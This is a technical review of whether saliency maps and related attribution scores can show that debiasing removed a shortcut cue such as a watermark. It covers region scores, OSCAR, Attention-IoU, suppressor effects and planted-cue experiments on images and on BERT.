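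The test images should include some that contain the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recommends using such images and computing saliency maps for the class associated with the cue, which here means watermarked pictures and the "dog" output. Clark and colleagues made a watermarked copy of every unmarked test picture, so they could also compare the maps for each picture with and without the watermark. This comparison is useful because a watermark's brightness or sharpness can affect the map regardless of what the network has learned.

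Before comparing any maps, Adebayo and colleagues checked that their networks differed in how much they relied on the cue. They added the cue to pictures that a network had not assigned to the cue's class, and counted how often its answer switched to that class. They treated a network as reliant on the cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue they tested. Without a check like this, two maps could look similar because the debiasing had failed.

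Marking the region in advance prevents regression to the mean from being mistaken for an effect of the new data. If researchers draw the region around the brightest patch of the old maps, the new maps will probably be fainter there even if the new data had no effect, because part of that brightness was due to chance. Picking the test pictures with the most striking old maps causes the same problem. The outline should come from the cue itself, such as the fixed position of the watermark, and stay in the same place on pictures without a watermark, since a network may treat a missing watermark as evidence for "cat".

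### Scoring the maps

Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, propose four scores for cues that fit roughly inside a rectangle. Let $p_{ij}$ be the importance of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $P$ the whole image and $R$ the region of interest, with $|P|$ and $|R|$ for their numbers of pixels. The relevance fraction is the share of all importance that falls inside the region:

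$$\mathrm{RF}=\frac{S_R}{S_P},$$

where $S_R$ is the sum of $p_{ij}$ over the region and $S_P$ the sum over the whole image.

A large region will have a high relevance fraction even if the network pays it no special attention. Clark and colleagues therefore used relative importance, which divides the relevance fraction by the region's share of the image area:

$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{\mathrm{RF}}{|R|/|P|} .$$

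If a region covers 5% of the image and receives 20% of the importance, its relative importance is 4. The highest possible value depends on the region's size. It is 20 for a region that covers 5% of the image and 2 for one that covers half, so values for regions of very different sizes are hard to compare.

Both scores need maps without negative values. If the pixels in the region add up to +3 and the rest of the image to −2, the total is 1 and the relevance fraction is 300%. Taking absolute values first solves this.

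Both scores are also shares, so they can fall even when the region's own importance stays the same. Suppose the old network gives the region 2 units of importance and the rest of the image 8. If the new network gives the region 2 and the rest 18, the relevance fraction falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The new network may be using the watermark as much as before while using more of the animal.

The average difference in region compares the old and new maps of one image pixel by pixel:

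$$\mathrm{ADR}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\left(p^{\text{old}}_{ij}-p^{\text{new}}_{ij}\right).$$

A positive average difference means that importance in the region has fallen, but the average difference also depends on the scale of the maps. If every score in the new map is half as large, the average difference is positive even though no importance has moved. Scaling each map to a total of 1 removes this problem, but the average difference then equals $(\mathrm{RF}_{\text{old}}-\mathrm{RF}_{\text{new}})/|R|$, so it gives no information beyond the relevance fractions.

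An average can also hide a fall in one part of the region and a rise in another. The decreased intensity fraction is the proportion of the region's pixels whose importance fell:

$$\mathrm{DIF}=\frac{\text{number of pixels in }R\text{ with }p^{\text{new}}_{ij}<p^{\text{old}}_{ij}}{|R|} .$$

This score ignores the size of each change, so a pixel that dims by a thousandth counts as much as one that goes dark. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds would typically score around 0.5, so a score of 0.55 after debiasing is not impressive.

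The fourth score is a t-test on the paired differences. For each image $k$, the researchers subtract the region's average importance in the new map from its average in the old map to get $d_k$. With $n$ images, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation across images. Sztukiewicz and colleagues record a 1 if the test finds a fall with $p<0.01$, and a 0 otherwise. The test is one-sided, so a 0 can mean no change or a rise.

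Because $t$ grows with $n$, a large test set can make a tiny change statistically significant. If the relevance fraction fell by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across 10,000 images, $t$ would be 4 and $p$ far below 0.01. But such a drop could take the watermark's share of the relevance from 20% to only 19.8%, which would not be a successful repair.

This happens with real maps too. Clark and colleagues found that the watermark had slightly higher relative importance in networks trained on the confounded set than in those trained on the balanced set. A related statistical test gave a p-value below $10^{-16}$ for every attribution method, but the choice between these two training sets explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the scores.

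A t-test across images has another weakness if there is only one old network and one new one. Ten thousand test images provide plenty of evidence that these two networks differ, but the training data and the random seed each changed only once, so either could explain the difference. To attribute the difference to the data, researchers have to compare it with the differences between networks trained on the same data with different seeds.

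### A worked example with three images

The following numbers are invented. A watermark covers 5% of each image, and researchers train five networks on the confounded set and five on the balanced set. For any one image, the relevance fraction has a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds. The difference between two averages of five networks then has a standard error of

$$0.03\times\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx 0.019 .$$

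Chance alone will usually produce a difference of less than about twice that, so a change under about 0.04 is within the noise.

| Image | Relevance fraction, old | Relevance fraction, new | Relative importance, old | Relative importance, new | Change in relevance fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 1.6 | −0.12, a clear fall |
| B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.02, within the noise |
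| C | 0.10 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 3.2 | +0.06, a clear rise |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.140 | 3.3 | 2.8 | −0.027 |

The average falls, but only image A clearly improved, and even there the watermark receives 1.6 times as much importance as an average part of the image. Image C got worse and needs a closer look. The watermark may cover the cat's ears in that picture, so the region could have gained importance because the network learned to use the ears rather than the watermark.

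With only these three images, a t-test would not be significant ($t\approx0.5$). If the test set contained 100 images like each of them, the average would be the same but $t$ would be about 6.3. That would look decisive, even though a third of the images had got worse and another third had hardly changed. A plot of all the changes, or a count of the clear falls and clear rises, shows this mix much better than the average or the p-value.

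In a set of 1,000 images, roughly 35 would pass the 0.04 line by chance even if the two training sets had the same effect. That number could vary a lot because all the images share the same ten networks. One way to measure it is to train ten networks on the confounded set alone and compare five of them with the other five. The comparison between the two training sets should produce far more clear changes than this one.

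### Neckties and smiles

Sztukiewicz and colleagues applied their scores to CelebA faces. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network to recognise smiles, with neckties as the potential shortcut. They undersampled the data to set the correlation between neckties and smiles at levels from 0 to 0.8. They then tried several ways of debiasing the trained network and tested the results on faces where neckties and smiles were unrelated.

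The original network relied considerably on the necktie area, especially in people with neckties who weren't smiling. In smiling people with neckties, the area had strongly negative scores, so it counted as evidence against a smile.

One debiasing method changed only the threshold at which the network's score counts as "smiling". This left the saliency maps unchanged, because they explain the score, and the threshold is applied after the score is computed. Adjusting the threshold can make error rates more equal between people with and without neckties, but the score depends on the necktie as much as before.

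Fine-tuning the network with a fairness objective changed the saliency maps, as did concept removal, which looks for the direction in a network's internal activations that represents neckties and reduces its influence. In maps averaged over 128 faces, Sztukiewicz and colleagues saw only modest changes after fine-tuning, whereas one concept-removal method left the necktie area almost blank in three of the four groups of faces. But one of the fine-tuning methods did very well on the numerical scores. Positive and negative values can cancel out in the averaged maps, so the scores for individual faces are probably more informative here.

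The researchers also measured the largest gap in true-positive or false-positive rates between people with and without neckties. Most methods reduced this gap, and it was smallest for the fine-tuning method that did well on the map scores. Concept removal reduced the gap although it was not designed to, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat. The same pattern appeared when they replaced neckties with hats, and LRP with Integrated Gradients. This is fairly good evidence that map scores and fairness can improve together. However, all these methods change the model, and the faces used for debiasing had the same correlation between neckties and smiles as the original training set, so the experiment did not test whether balanced data would have the same effect.

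### Comparing whole maps

Scoring a region works only if researchers know where the cue is. A patient's sex, for example, may affect large parts of a chest X-ray in ways that no one could outline.

Adebayo and colleagues compared whole maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. Their three measures use different pairs of maps:

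- The *known spurious signal detection measure* compares a reliant network's map of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the maps of a reliant and a normal network on pictures without the cue. If they look alike, nothing in these maps would warn a user who doesn't know about the cue.
- The *false alarm measure* compares the two networks on pictures with the cue. If these maps look alike, a normal network may appear to rely on the cue.

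SSIM can show that two maps differ, but not whether the difference is related to the shortcut. OSCAR, a method from King's College London and the University of Warwick (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*), addresses this by adding a third network, an attribute predictor trained to recognise the suspected confound. It compares the test model, which might use a shortcut, with this predictor and with a balanced model trained for the same task. If the test model relies on the confound, its maps should differ from the balanced model's in ways that make them more like the attribute predictor's.

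In the CelebA experiment, the test model learned to recognise blond hair from 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The balanced model learned the same task from 2,500 faces in each group, except blond men, of whom only 1,374 were available. The attribute predictor learned to tell men from women using the same faces as the balanced model.

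OSCAR divides every map into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and ranks them by average importance. The median rank of each region over all test images gives a *rank profile* for each network. The method then fits the test model's profile to the balanced model's profile with a straight line and keeps the residuals, the part that the line leaves unexplained. It does the same for the attribute predictor. If $e_{T,r}$ and $e_{A,r}$ are the two residuals for region $r$, their correlation is

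$$\rho=\frac{\sum_r e_{T,r}\,e_{A,r}}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_{T,r}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r e_{A,r}^2}} .$$

This partial correlation measures how similar the test model and the attribute predictor are beyond what they share with the balanced model. Each region's term in the upper sum is its contribution, and plotting these terms gives a map of the suspected shortcut. Achara and colleagues also computed the plain correlation between the test model and the attribute predictor, and a version that removes the balanced model's influence from the test model only.

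The partial correlations were high in all three datasets. For ResNet-50, they were about 0.96 on CelebA, 0.90 to 0.92 on CheXpert (chest X-rays), and 0.89 on ADNI (brain scans from an Alzheimer's disease study). The task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert and Alzheimer's disease in ADNI, with the patient's sex as the confound in both. For InceptionV3, another image network, the correlations were somewhat lower, at about 0.85 on CelebA and 0.76 to 0.80 on CheXpert.

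The researchers then gradually balanced the training data by raising the share of examples that go against the association, such as blond men, from 0.5% to 40%. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose, while the partial correlation fell towards zero on CheXpert and became negative on CelebA. The negative value means that the test model's maps now differed from the balanced model's in the opposite direction to the way the attribute predictor's maps did. The plain correlation changed less, so it was a poorer guide to how much the shortcut had weakened.

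The amount of information the networks encoded about sex barely changed across training sets. A probe on the CelebA ResNet-50 distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.98 when the network was trained on the most biased set and 0.97 when it was trained on the balanced one. As in the experiments by Brown and colleagues on patient age, the information a network encoded poorly predicted its behavior.

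Achara and colleagues trained each network with 100 random seeds to check stability, and the partial correlations for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 varied little. Some other networks were more sensitive to the attribution method. VGG16 gave steadier results with LRP than with Grad-CAM, and MobileNetV3 gave steadier results with Grad-CAM.

The best evidence that the regions matter comes from an experiment that used the region scores to reweight the network's last feature maps, reducing the influence of areas linked to the shortcut and increasing that of areas linked to the task. On CelebA, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst-classified group from 21% to 75%. With the region scores moved to random places, accuracy averaged 21%. On CheXpert, ResNet-50 improved only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3 fell from 35% to 33%.

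OSCAR has several weaknesses as a way to check debiased data. It compares ranks, which discard the size of a difference, so a watermark can fall from 20% to 8% of the importance and still be the top-ranked region. Each region must also show the same part of the subject in every image, which is roughly true of cropped faces and chest X-rays but not of photographs of dogs. The balanced model may still use the shortcut to some extent, and the calculation then removes part of what it is supposed to find.

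Its p-values may also be too small, because they come from shuffling the regions as if each were independent of its neighbours. For images of the size used on CelebA, the last layer of ResNet-50 has only 49 cells, which Grad-CAM stretches to cover up to 256 regions.

### Keeping the images separate

A median over the whole test set can hide disagreements like the one in the three-image example. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the partial correlation for each image separately. They then sort the images into eight groups by where the shortcut and the intended evidence seem to lie, and average the results over four independently trained models.

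The groups differed considerably. In one CelebA group, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical faces. Of those ten faces, nine were men and eight were blond. Across datasets, the 20% of images that the method rated riskiest contained much more than 20% of the errors. The groups are therefore useful for deciding which images to inspect, whether or not the maps locate the shortcut correctly.

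The evidence on location is mixed. Covering the areas linked to the task reduced accuracy more than covering random areas did in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Covering the areas linked to the shortcut should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, but it did so only in some cases and widened the gap in others. These results are hard to interpret because covering part of an image also makes it unlike the training data.

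The formula may be one reason, because a region contributes positively when both residuals are low as well as when both are high. For example, residuals of −1.5 and −2 multiply to +3. A bright spot on the shortcut map may therefore be a place that both networks use unusually little, in which case covering it would not remove any shortcut.

### Measuring the overlap between maps

Attention-IoU is a simpler alternative that needs no balanced model. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, scale two maps to a total of 1, call them $\hat M_1$ and $\hat M_2$, and calculate

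$$\frac{\sum_{ij}(\hat M_1)_{ij}(\hat M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}\left(\frac{\hat M_1+\hat M_2}{2}\right)_{ij}^2} .$$

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap, but it is not a percentage of shared area. For example, if all the importance in one map is on the left half of a picture and the importance in the other is spread evenly over both halves, the score is 0.8. The *mask score* compares a map with the outline of an object, and the *heatmap score* compares the maps of two attributes, such as blond hair and being male.

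On Waterbirds, Serianni and colleagues trained 20 networks at each level of bias. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, the average mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 81% to 21%. The researchers describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but in relative terms the score fell by 42% and the accuracy by 74%, so the mask score fell along with accuracy but was a poor measure of how much accuracy was lost.

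On CelebA, Serianni and colleagues varied the correlation between hair type and being male from −0.5 to −0.1. Weakening the correlation reduced the overlap between the saliency maps for wavy hair and those for "male", but the overlap for blond hair did not change significantly. They suggest that blond hair and being male share some unlabelled confound, which rebalancing by the two labels would not remove.

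OSCAR detected a large change for the same pair of attributes, possibly because it covered a much wider range of correlations, from −0.99 to −0.2. Attention-IoU may also be less sensitive because it compares two maps directly, like OSCAR's plain correlation, which was the less sensitive measure in that study. The unchanged overlap for blond hair is therefore only weak evidence of a hidden confound.

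Saliency maps can overlap even when they reflect different features. In the CelebA experiment, wearing glasses and being male were only weakly correlated, at 0.26, but their maps had a heatmap score of 0.86. To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained separate networks to recognise men, some using only faces with glasses and others only faces without. For the networks trained on faces with glasses, the maps mainly highlighted the mouth, apparently because the glasses hid useful features around the eyes. The original overlap arose because the two tasks relied on different features in the same place. A watermark across a dog's face would create the same ambiguity for any score based only on location.

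## Whether saliency maps show what a model has learned

All these scores rest on the assumption that a saliency map changes when a network's use of the cue changes. Clark and colleagues tested this assumption with their dog and cat photographs. The networks trained on the confounded set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced test pictures, while the AUROC of those trained on the balanced set stayed at 0.89. If maps show what a network has learned, the two groups should produce clearly different maps of the same watermarked picture, but the maps were very similar.

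### Five explanations for a bright watermark

The researchers compared five possible reasons why a map might highlight a watermark:

- **Informativeness.** Maps highlight features that predicted the label in training. The confounded networks should then give the watermark far more importance than the others do. Because the watermark always sat in the same place, its absence there suggested a cat, so the empty spot should matter in unmarked pictures too.
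- **Suppression.** Maps also highlight features that help a network remove noise. The balanced networks had to see past the watermark in half of their training pictures, so they should give it much more importance than the cue-free networks do.
- **Novelty.** Maps highlight things the network never met in training. Only the cue-free networks should then emphasise the watermark.
- **Visual salience.** Maps highlight whatever is bright or sharp-edged. Every network should then emphasise the watermark when it is present, regardless of training.
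- **None of these, or a mixture.**

Saliency maps would reflect what a network had learned only under informativeness or suppression, and of these, only informativeness would make the maps good for finding shortcuts.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to every test picture, with and without the watermark. Besides Integrated Gradients and two variants of LRP, they used Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP scores from gradients, and Deconvolution, an early method that runs a network's layers in reverse. For comparison, they made two "maps" without a network. One was the picture's own pixel values, and the other was the output of a Laplace filter, which finds edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours.

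The table gives the average relative importance of the watermark in marked pictures, where 1 means no emphasis:

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Cue-free networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
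| Pixel values (no network) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

In unmarked pictures, the same area scored between 0.97 and 1.24 for every network and method. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while whether training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

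Visual salience is the explanation that best fits these figures. An edge filter, which uses no training data, emphasised the watermark about as much as the maps of the balanced networks did. Novelty also seems to play some part, because the cue-free networks gave the watermark the most importance with every method. Clark and colleagues accept that informativeness and novelty may both contribute a little.

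Judging by the table, saliency maps can mislead someone checking whether debiasing worked. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture. Integrated Gradients assigned it about 22% of the importance in the confounded networks and 20% in the balanced ones, so someone looking at the new maps could easily conclude that balancing had failed. Erasing the watermark from the training data would seem even less effective, since its share rose to 29% in networks trained without it.

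### Reversing the colour code

A watermark is brighter than its surroundings and has many sharp edges. To separate these properties, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same, the edges were equally strong, and the networks' AUROC barely changed.

With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three groups of networks. Integrated Gradients gave the same result for the confounded and balanced networks but showed no visible shift for the cue-free ones. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still emphasised the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges. So the two variants of LRP gave opposite results for the same networks and pictures.

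For Integrated Gradients, much of this comes from multiplying by each pixel's distance from a baseline that is normally zero. Suppose a linear network gives a pixel the weight $w$ and the pixel has a brightness of 0.9, so its score is $0.9w$. If the colour code is reversed, the pixel's value becomes 0.1, and the network needs the weight $-w$ to respond to brightness as before. The score is then $-0.1w$, a ninth of its previous size, although the network responds to the picture in the same way.

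### Changing the brightness of whole pictures

Clark and colleagues ran a second study with 30,000 photographs, half of animals and half of vehicles. In the confounded set, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline set, every photograph had the same distribution of brightness.

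The shortcut was stronger than the watermark. Networks trained on the confounded set had an AUROC of 0.97 on pictures with the same confound but 0.64 on balanced ones. Networks trained on the balanced set had an AUROC of about 0.89 on both.

The researchers stored each picture as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much importance went to the lightness channel, because brightness has no outline within which to measure importance. With four of the five methods, this importance rose when they brightened a test picture and fell when they darkened it, whichever set the network had been trained on. In the confounded set, unusual darkness was as informative as unusual brightness, so a map that showed what the network had learned should have given lightness more importance in both cases.

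Deconvolution did roughly that, giving lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures for the confounded networks and showing no such difference for the others. It is still hard to recommend on this basis, because in the watermark study it was no better than the other methods at separating confounded from balanced networks.

### Suppressors

Even a perfectly accurate map can highlight a watermark that no longer affects a network's answers, because the network may be using it as a suppressor. Suppose a simplified network takes two patches of a picture as input. One covers the animal's ear, which has a brightness of 0.2 in cats and 0.4 in dogs, and the other covers a black background. The watermark adds 0.3 to both patches and is equally common in cats and dogs.

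| Picture | Ear patch, $x_1$ | Background patch, $x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no watermark | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cat, watermark | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dog, no watermark | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dog, watermark | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The background patch alone says nothing about the animal. The ear patch alone is ambiguous, because a marked cat is brighter than an unmarked dog, and no single cut-off classifies more than three of the four pictures correctly. But subtracting the background patch from the ear patch removes the watermark and separates cats from dogs perfectly. The best network therefore computes

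$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-x_2 .$$

For the marked dog, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the ear patch a score of +0.7 and the background patch, which contains only the watermark, a score of −0.3. The background patch therefore gets 30% of the importance in absolute terms. But adding the watermark to any picture leaves the output unchanged, because the 0.3 it adds to one patch cancels the 0.3 it adds to the other. So the network does not rely on the watermark, even though it uses the watermark's pixels.

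Trying to "correct" this network would make it worse. Clark and colleagues make the same point about a model that predicts criminal reoffending and uses race or sex only to remove their influence from other features. They also warn that a common check on saliency maps gives higher scores to methods that highlight suppressors. The check deletes the pixels a map marks as most important and tests whether performance drops. In the example, blacking out only the background patch raises the network's output for the marked cat from 0.2 to 0.5, which makes the cat look like a dog.

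Suppression probably wasn't the main reason the watermarks were bright in their experiment. The cue-free networks could not have learned to subtract the watermark, but they still gave it more importance than the balanced networks did.

### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues used only one type of network, a fairly small one with three convolutional layers, and larger networks might give different results. They also left every attribution method at its default settings, arguing that users cannot tune a method to find a cue they don't know about. This argument is reasonable for discovering shortcuts, but less so for checking debiased data, where the cue is known.

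The figure of 2% to 3% makes the maps look less informative than they are, because it is calculated from marked and unmarked pictures together. Training hardly affects the watermark's measured importance in unmarked pictures, and the large difference between marked and unmarked pictures adds variation unrelated to training. For marked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that whether training was confounded or balanced explains about 9% of the variation with Deconvolution, 11% with Integrated Gradients and 19% with LRP-αβ.

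This difference is still too small to judge a network from one map. With Integrated Gradients, a random marked picture would score higher in the confounded networks than another random marked picture would in the balanced networks about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each score is an average over five networks, so a single network would probably be even harder to classify. But comparing averages over many pictures could detect the difference.

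The high scores of the cue-free networks may also be partly correct. These networks had an AUROC of 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark, but 0.85 when it appeared mostly on dogs. If the watermark only added noise, the two figures should be about equal. The lower AUROC suggests that the unfamiliar watermark shifted the networks' predictions towards "cat". In that case, a map that highlighted the watermark correctly showed that it affected the network's output, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

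The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is therefore the most useful one, but even there the researchers measured reliance on the watermark only through AUROC. They did not report how much adding the watermark changed each picture's output, so they could not check whether outputs changed most for the pictures whose maps showed the watermark most brightly.

Taking absolute values may have hidden some of the difference. If the signs were kept, the watermark's two contributions in the suppressor example would cancel, while those in a confounded network should mostly point towards "dog" and cancel less.

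The shortcut was also only partial. The confounded networks still did fairly well without it, so they had clearly learned a lot about the animals. A network that relied entirely on the watermark might produce more distinctive maps. The lightness study is some evidence against this possibility, since its networks depended heavily on brightness and their maps still changed little. However, a cue that covers the whole picture is a harder test for saliency maps.

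### Earlier tests with planted cues

Researchers had doubted saliency maps for several years before Adebayo and colleagues tested them in 2022. The team trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted three cues in the images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They compared networks that relied on a cue with normal networks that did not.

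The maps usually highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps from the reliant network had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Maps from the normal network had a similarity of 0.76, wrongly suggesting that it relied on the tag slightly more. Integrated Gradients did better on the hand X-rays, with similarities of 0.67 for the reliant network and 0.46 for the normal one. All the methods did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

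Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some people saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. Their median rating for a network that relied on a planted cue was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. People who saw no explanation gave it a 4, so the maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it had received both a warning and an explanation from TCAV, a method that tests a network's sensitivity to a concept defined by example pictures.

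Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that the similarity scores were at fault. They made artificial maps that either identified the cue perfectly or contained only random noise. On the measure of how well maps reveal a known cue, the perfect maps scored 1.00 and the random ones 0.97. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the result probably depends on how the maps are scaled. Either way, similarity scores from different studies are hard to compare.

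Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human viewer with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on saliency maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from the maps of the remaining 60 which ones relied on the cue. On dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time with Integrated Gradients maps when the cue was a small square, and 83% when it was a stripe. On 3dshapes, which contains rendered solid objects, it was right almost every time.

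The classifier succeeded even on maps of 3dshapes pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, though people could see nothing unusual in those maps. Maps can therefore contain information about a network's training that viewers miss, but that information may not concern the cue. One group of networks had learned from altered pictures and the other from clean ones, and the classifier may have detected some other effect of that difference. It also needed many example networks that relied on the same cue, which nobody would have for an unknown shortcut.

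Such tests are easier with text, because researchers can plant a meaningless word and know exactly where it is. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). In a summary with the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022) describe an experiment in which researchers trained BERT, a widely used language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The researchers inserted two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the reviews. When both appeared, their order determined the label, but either word alone had no effect on it. The model trained on these altered reviews correctly labelled every review containing both words, while a model trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on them.

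The researchers then measured how often each attribution method ranked the two words at the top:

| Method | Share of top-ranked words that were planted |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.31 |

Gradient L2 measures the overall size of the gradient for each word, and Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the word's numerical representation. LIME hides words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Earlier researchers had considered Gradient L2 inferior, so its perfect score was surprising. All the methods easily found single planted words. But Filippova and Ebert caution that a method that works for one model may fail for another, and that even the placeholder LIME uses for hidden words can change the result.

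These scores come from a model known to rely on the planted words, so they measure how often a method misses a shortcut but not how often it reports one the model doesn't use. An invented word also stands out in a review, so a method that simply favoured unusual words would do well on this test.

### Experiments in which attribution followed the cue

Since then, researchers have moved from inspecting single maps to combining many of them. Achara and colleagues point out that most earlier analyses examined one image at a time and had no statistical test for a whole dataset, so they designed OSCAR to provide one. Three other recent studies also varied how common a cue was in the training data and found that attribution changed with it.

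Hinns and Martens (2025) ran the most direct test in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. A segmentation model divided each test picture into named parts, such as eyes, mane and watermark. They then ranked the parts by the absolute value of each part's average signed LRP score.

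The watermark ranked clearly higher once it appeared on about 15% of the zebra training pictures. Accuracy on clean and watermarked test pictures stayed similar until about 25% of the zebra training pictures had the watermark. All the networks received the same watermarked test pictures, so visual salience cannot explain the change in ranking. This is good evidence that maps reflect training to some extent, although the researchers describe only one network for each training set, so part of the change could be due to the random seed.

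However, the ranking was a poor measure of how much the networks relied on the watermark. At 25%, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, and accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between clean and watermarked pictures. When the shortcut was strongest, the rank was 1.5 and the difference was 50 points. Debiasing could therefore remove most of the harm while the watermark remained one of the highest-ranked parts of the picture.

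Hinns and Martens also compared networks trained on more and less biased pictures of activities such as climbing and fishing. In the network trained on less biased pictures, the person was generally more important and the rocks and water were less important. But this network was also trained differently, with random cropping and flipping, so the change in the data may not be the only reason.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to parts of the training pictures. Their method first computes how learning from a training picture would change the network's parameters, and how learning from the test picture would change them. The more closely the two changes point in the same direction, the more the training picture supports the test picture's correct label. If they point in opposite directions, the training picture counts against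 that label. The method then calculates which pixels of the training picture most affect this agreement.

One test used small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog pictures. Researchers varied the proportion of dog pictures with the patch from none to all, training networks at 17 levels. At test time, they put the patch on ships. As the patch became more common in training, the networks misclassified more of these ships, and a growing share of the most important training pixels fell inside the patch.

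A useful method should give this result, but the evidence is limited. For each proportion, Bacha and George used only five test pictures and the ten most harmful training pictures for each test picture. The share could also have risen because more of the selected training pictures contained a patch, since a picture without one has no patch to highlight. The maps are of training pictures, so they don't show that ordinary maps of test pictures would follow the cue in the same way.

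*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures how important a concept, such as "smiling", is to a network's predictions. A vision-language model, which matches pictures with text, finds suitable pictures and the patches where the concept appears. The method then covers those patches and records how much the network's predicted probability changes. To test the method, the researchers added a coloured block for each class to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, in steps of ten percentage points.

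As the networks came to depend on the blocks, their accuracy on clean pictures fell further below their accuracy on pictures with blocks, and the importance that Hide and Seek assigned to genuine concepts fell too. The correlation between the accuracy gap and this importance was 0.85 on CelebA (faces) and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes). With TCAV, there was no significant relationship on either dataset. The test measured the declining importance of the intended evidence, not the rising importance of the block. Hide and Seek is also closer to an experiment on the network's input than to a gradient-based saliency map, so its success does little to support the methods that Clark and colleagues tested.

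### Why the results differ

The studies by Hinns and Martens and by Clark and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile, because both used watermarks, ordinary test pictures and LRP. Yet a watermark that was absent from training received the most importance in one study and a low rank in the other.

Whether a saliency map shows what a model has learned probably depends largely on how researchers treat the signs of its values. An unfamiliar watermark may have many small, opposing effects on a network's output. These add up if researchers take the absolute value at each pixel, but largely cancel if they average over the watermark first. A learned shortcut should push the output consistently towards one class, so its effect would remain after averaging.

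Integrated Gradients shows how much information the signs can hold, because its scores for a picture add up to the change in output from the baseline. If researchers add the scores for the watermarked version and subtract the total for the unmarked version, the baseline cancels out:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x_{\text{marked}})-\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x_{\text{unmarked}})=F(x_{\text{marked}})-F(x_{\text{unmarked}}) .$$

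This exactly equals the network's reliance on the watermark for that picture, unless the map uses absolute values. But anyone who has the picture with and without the watermark can get the same number without a map, by running the network on each version.

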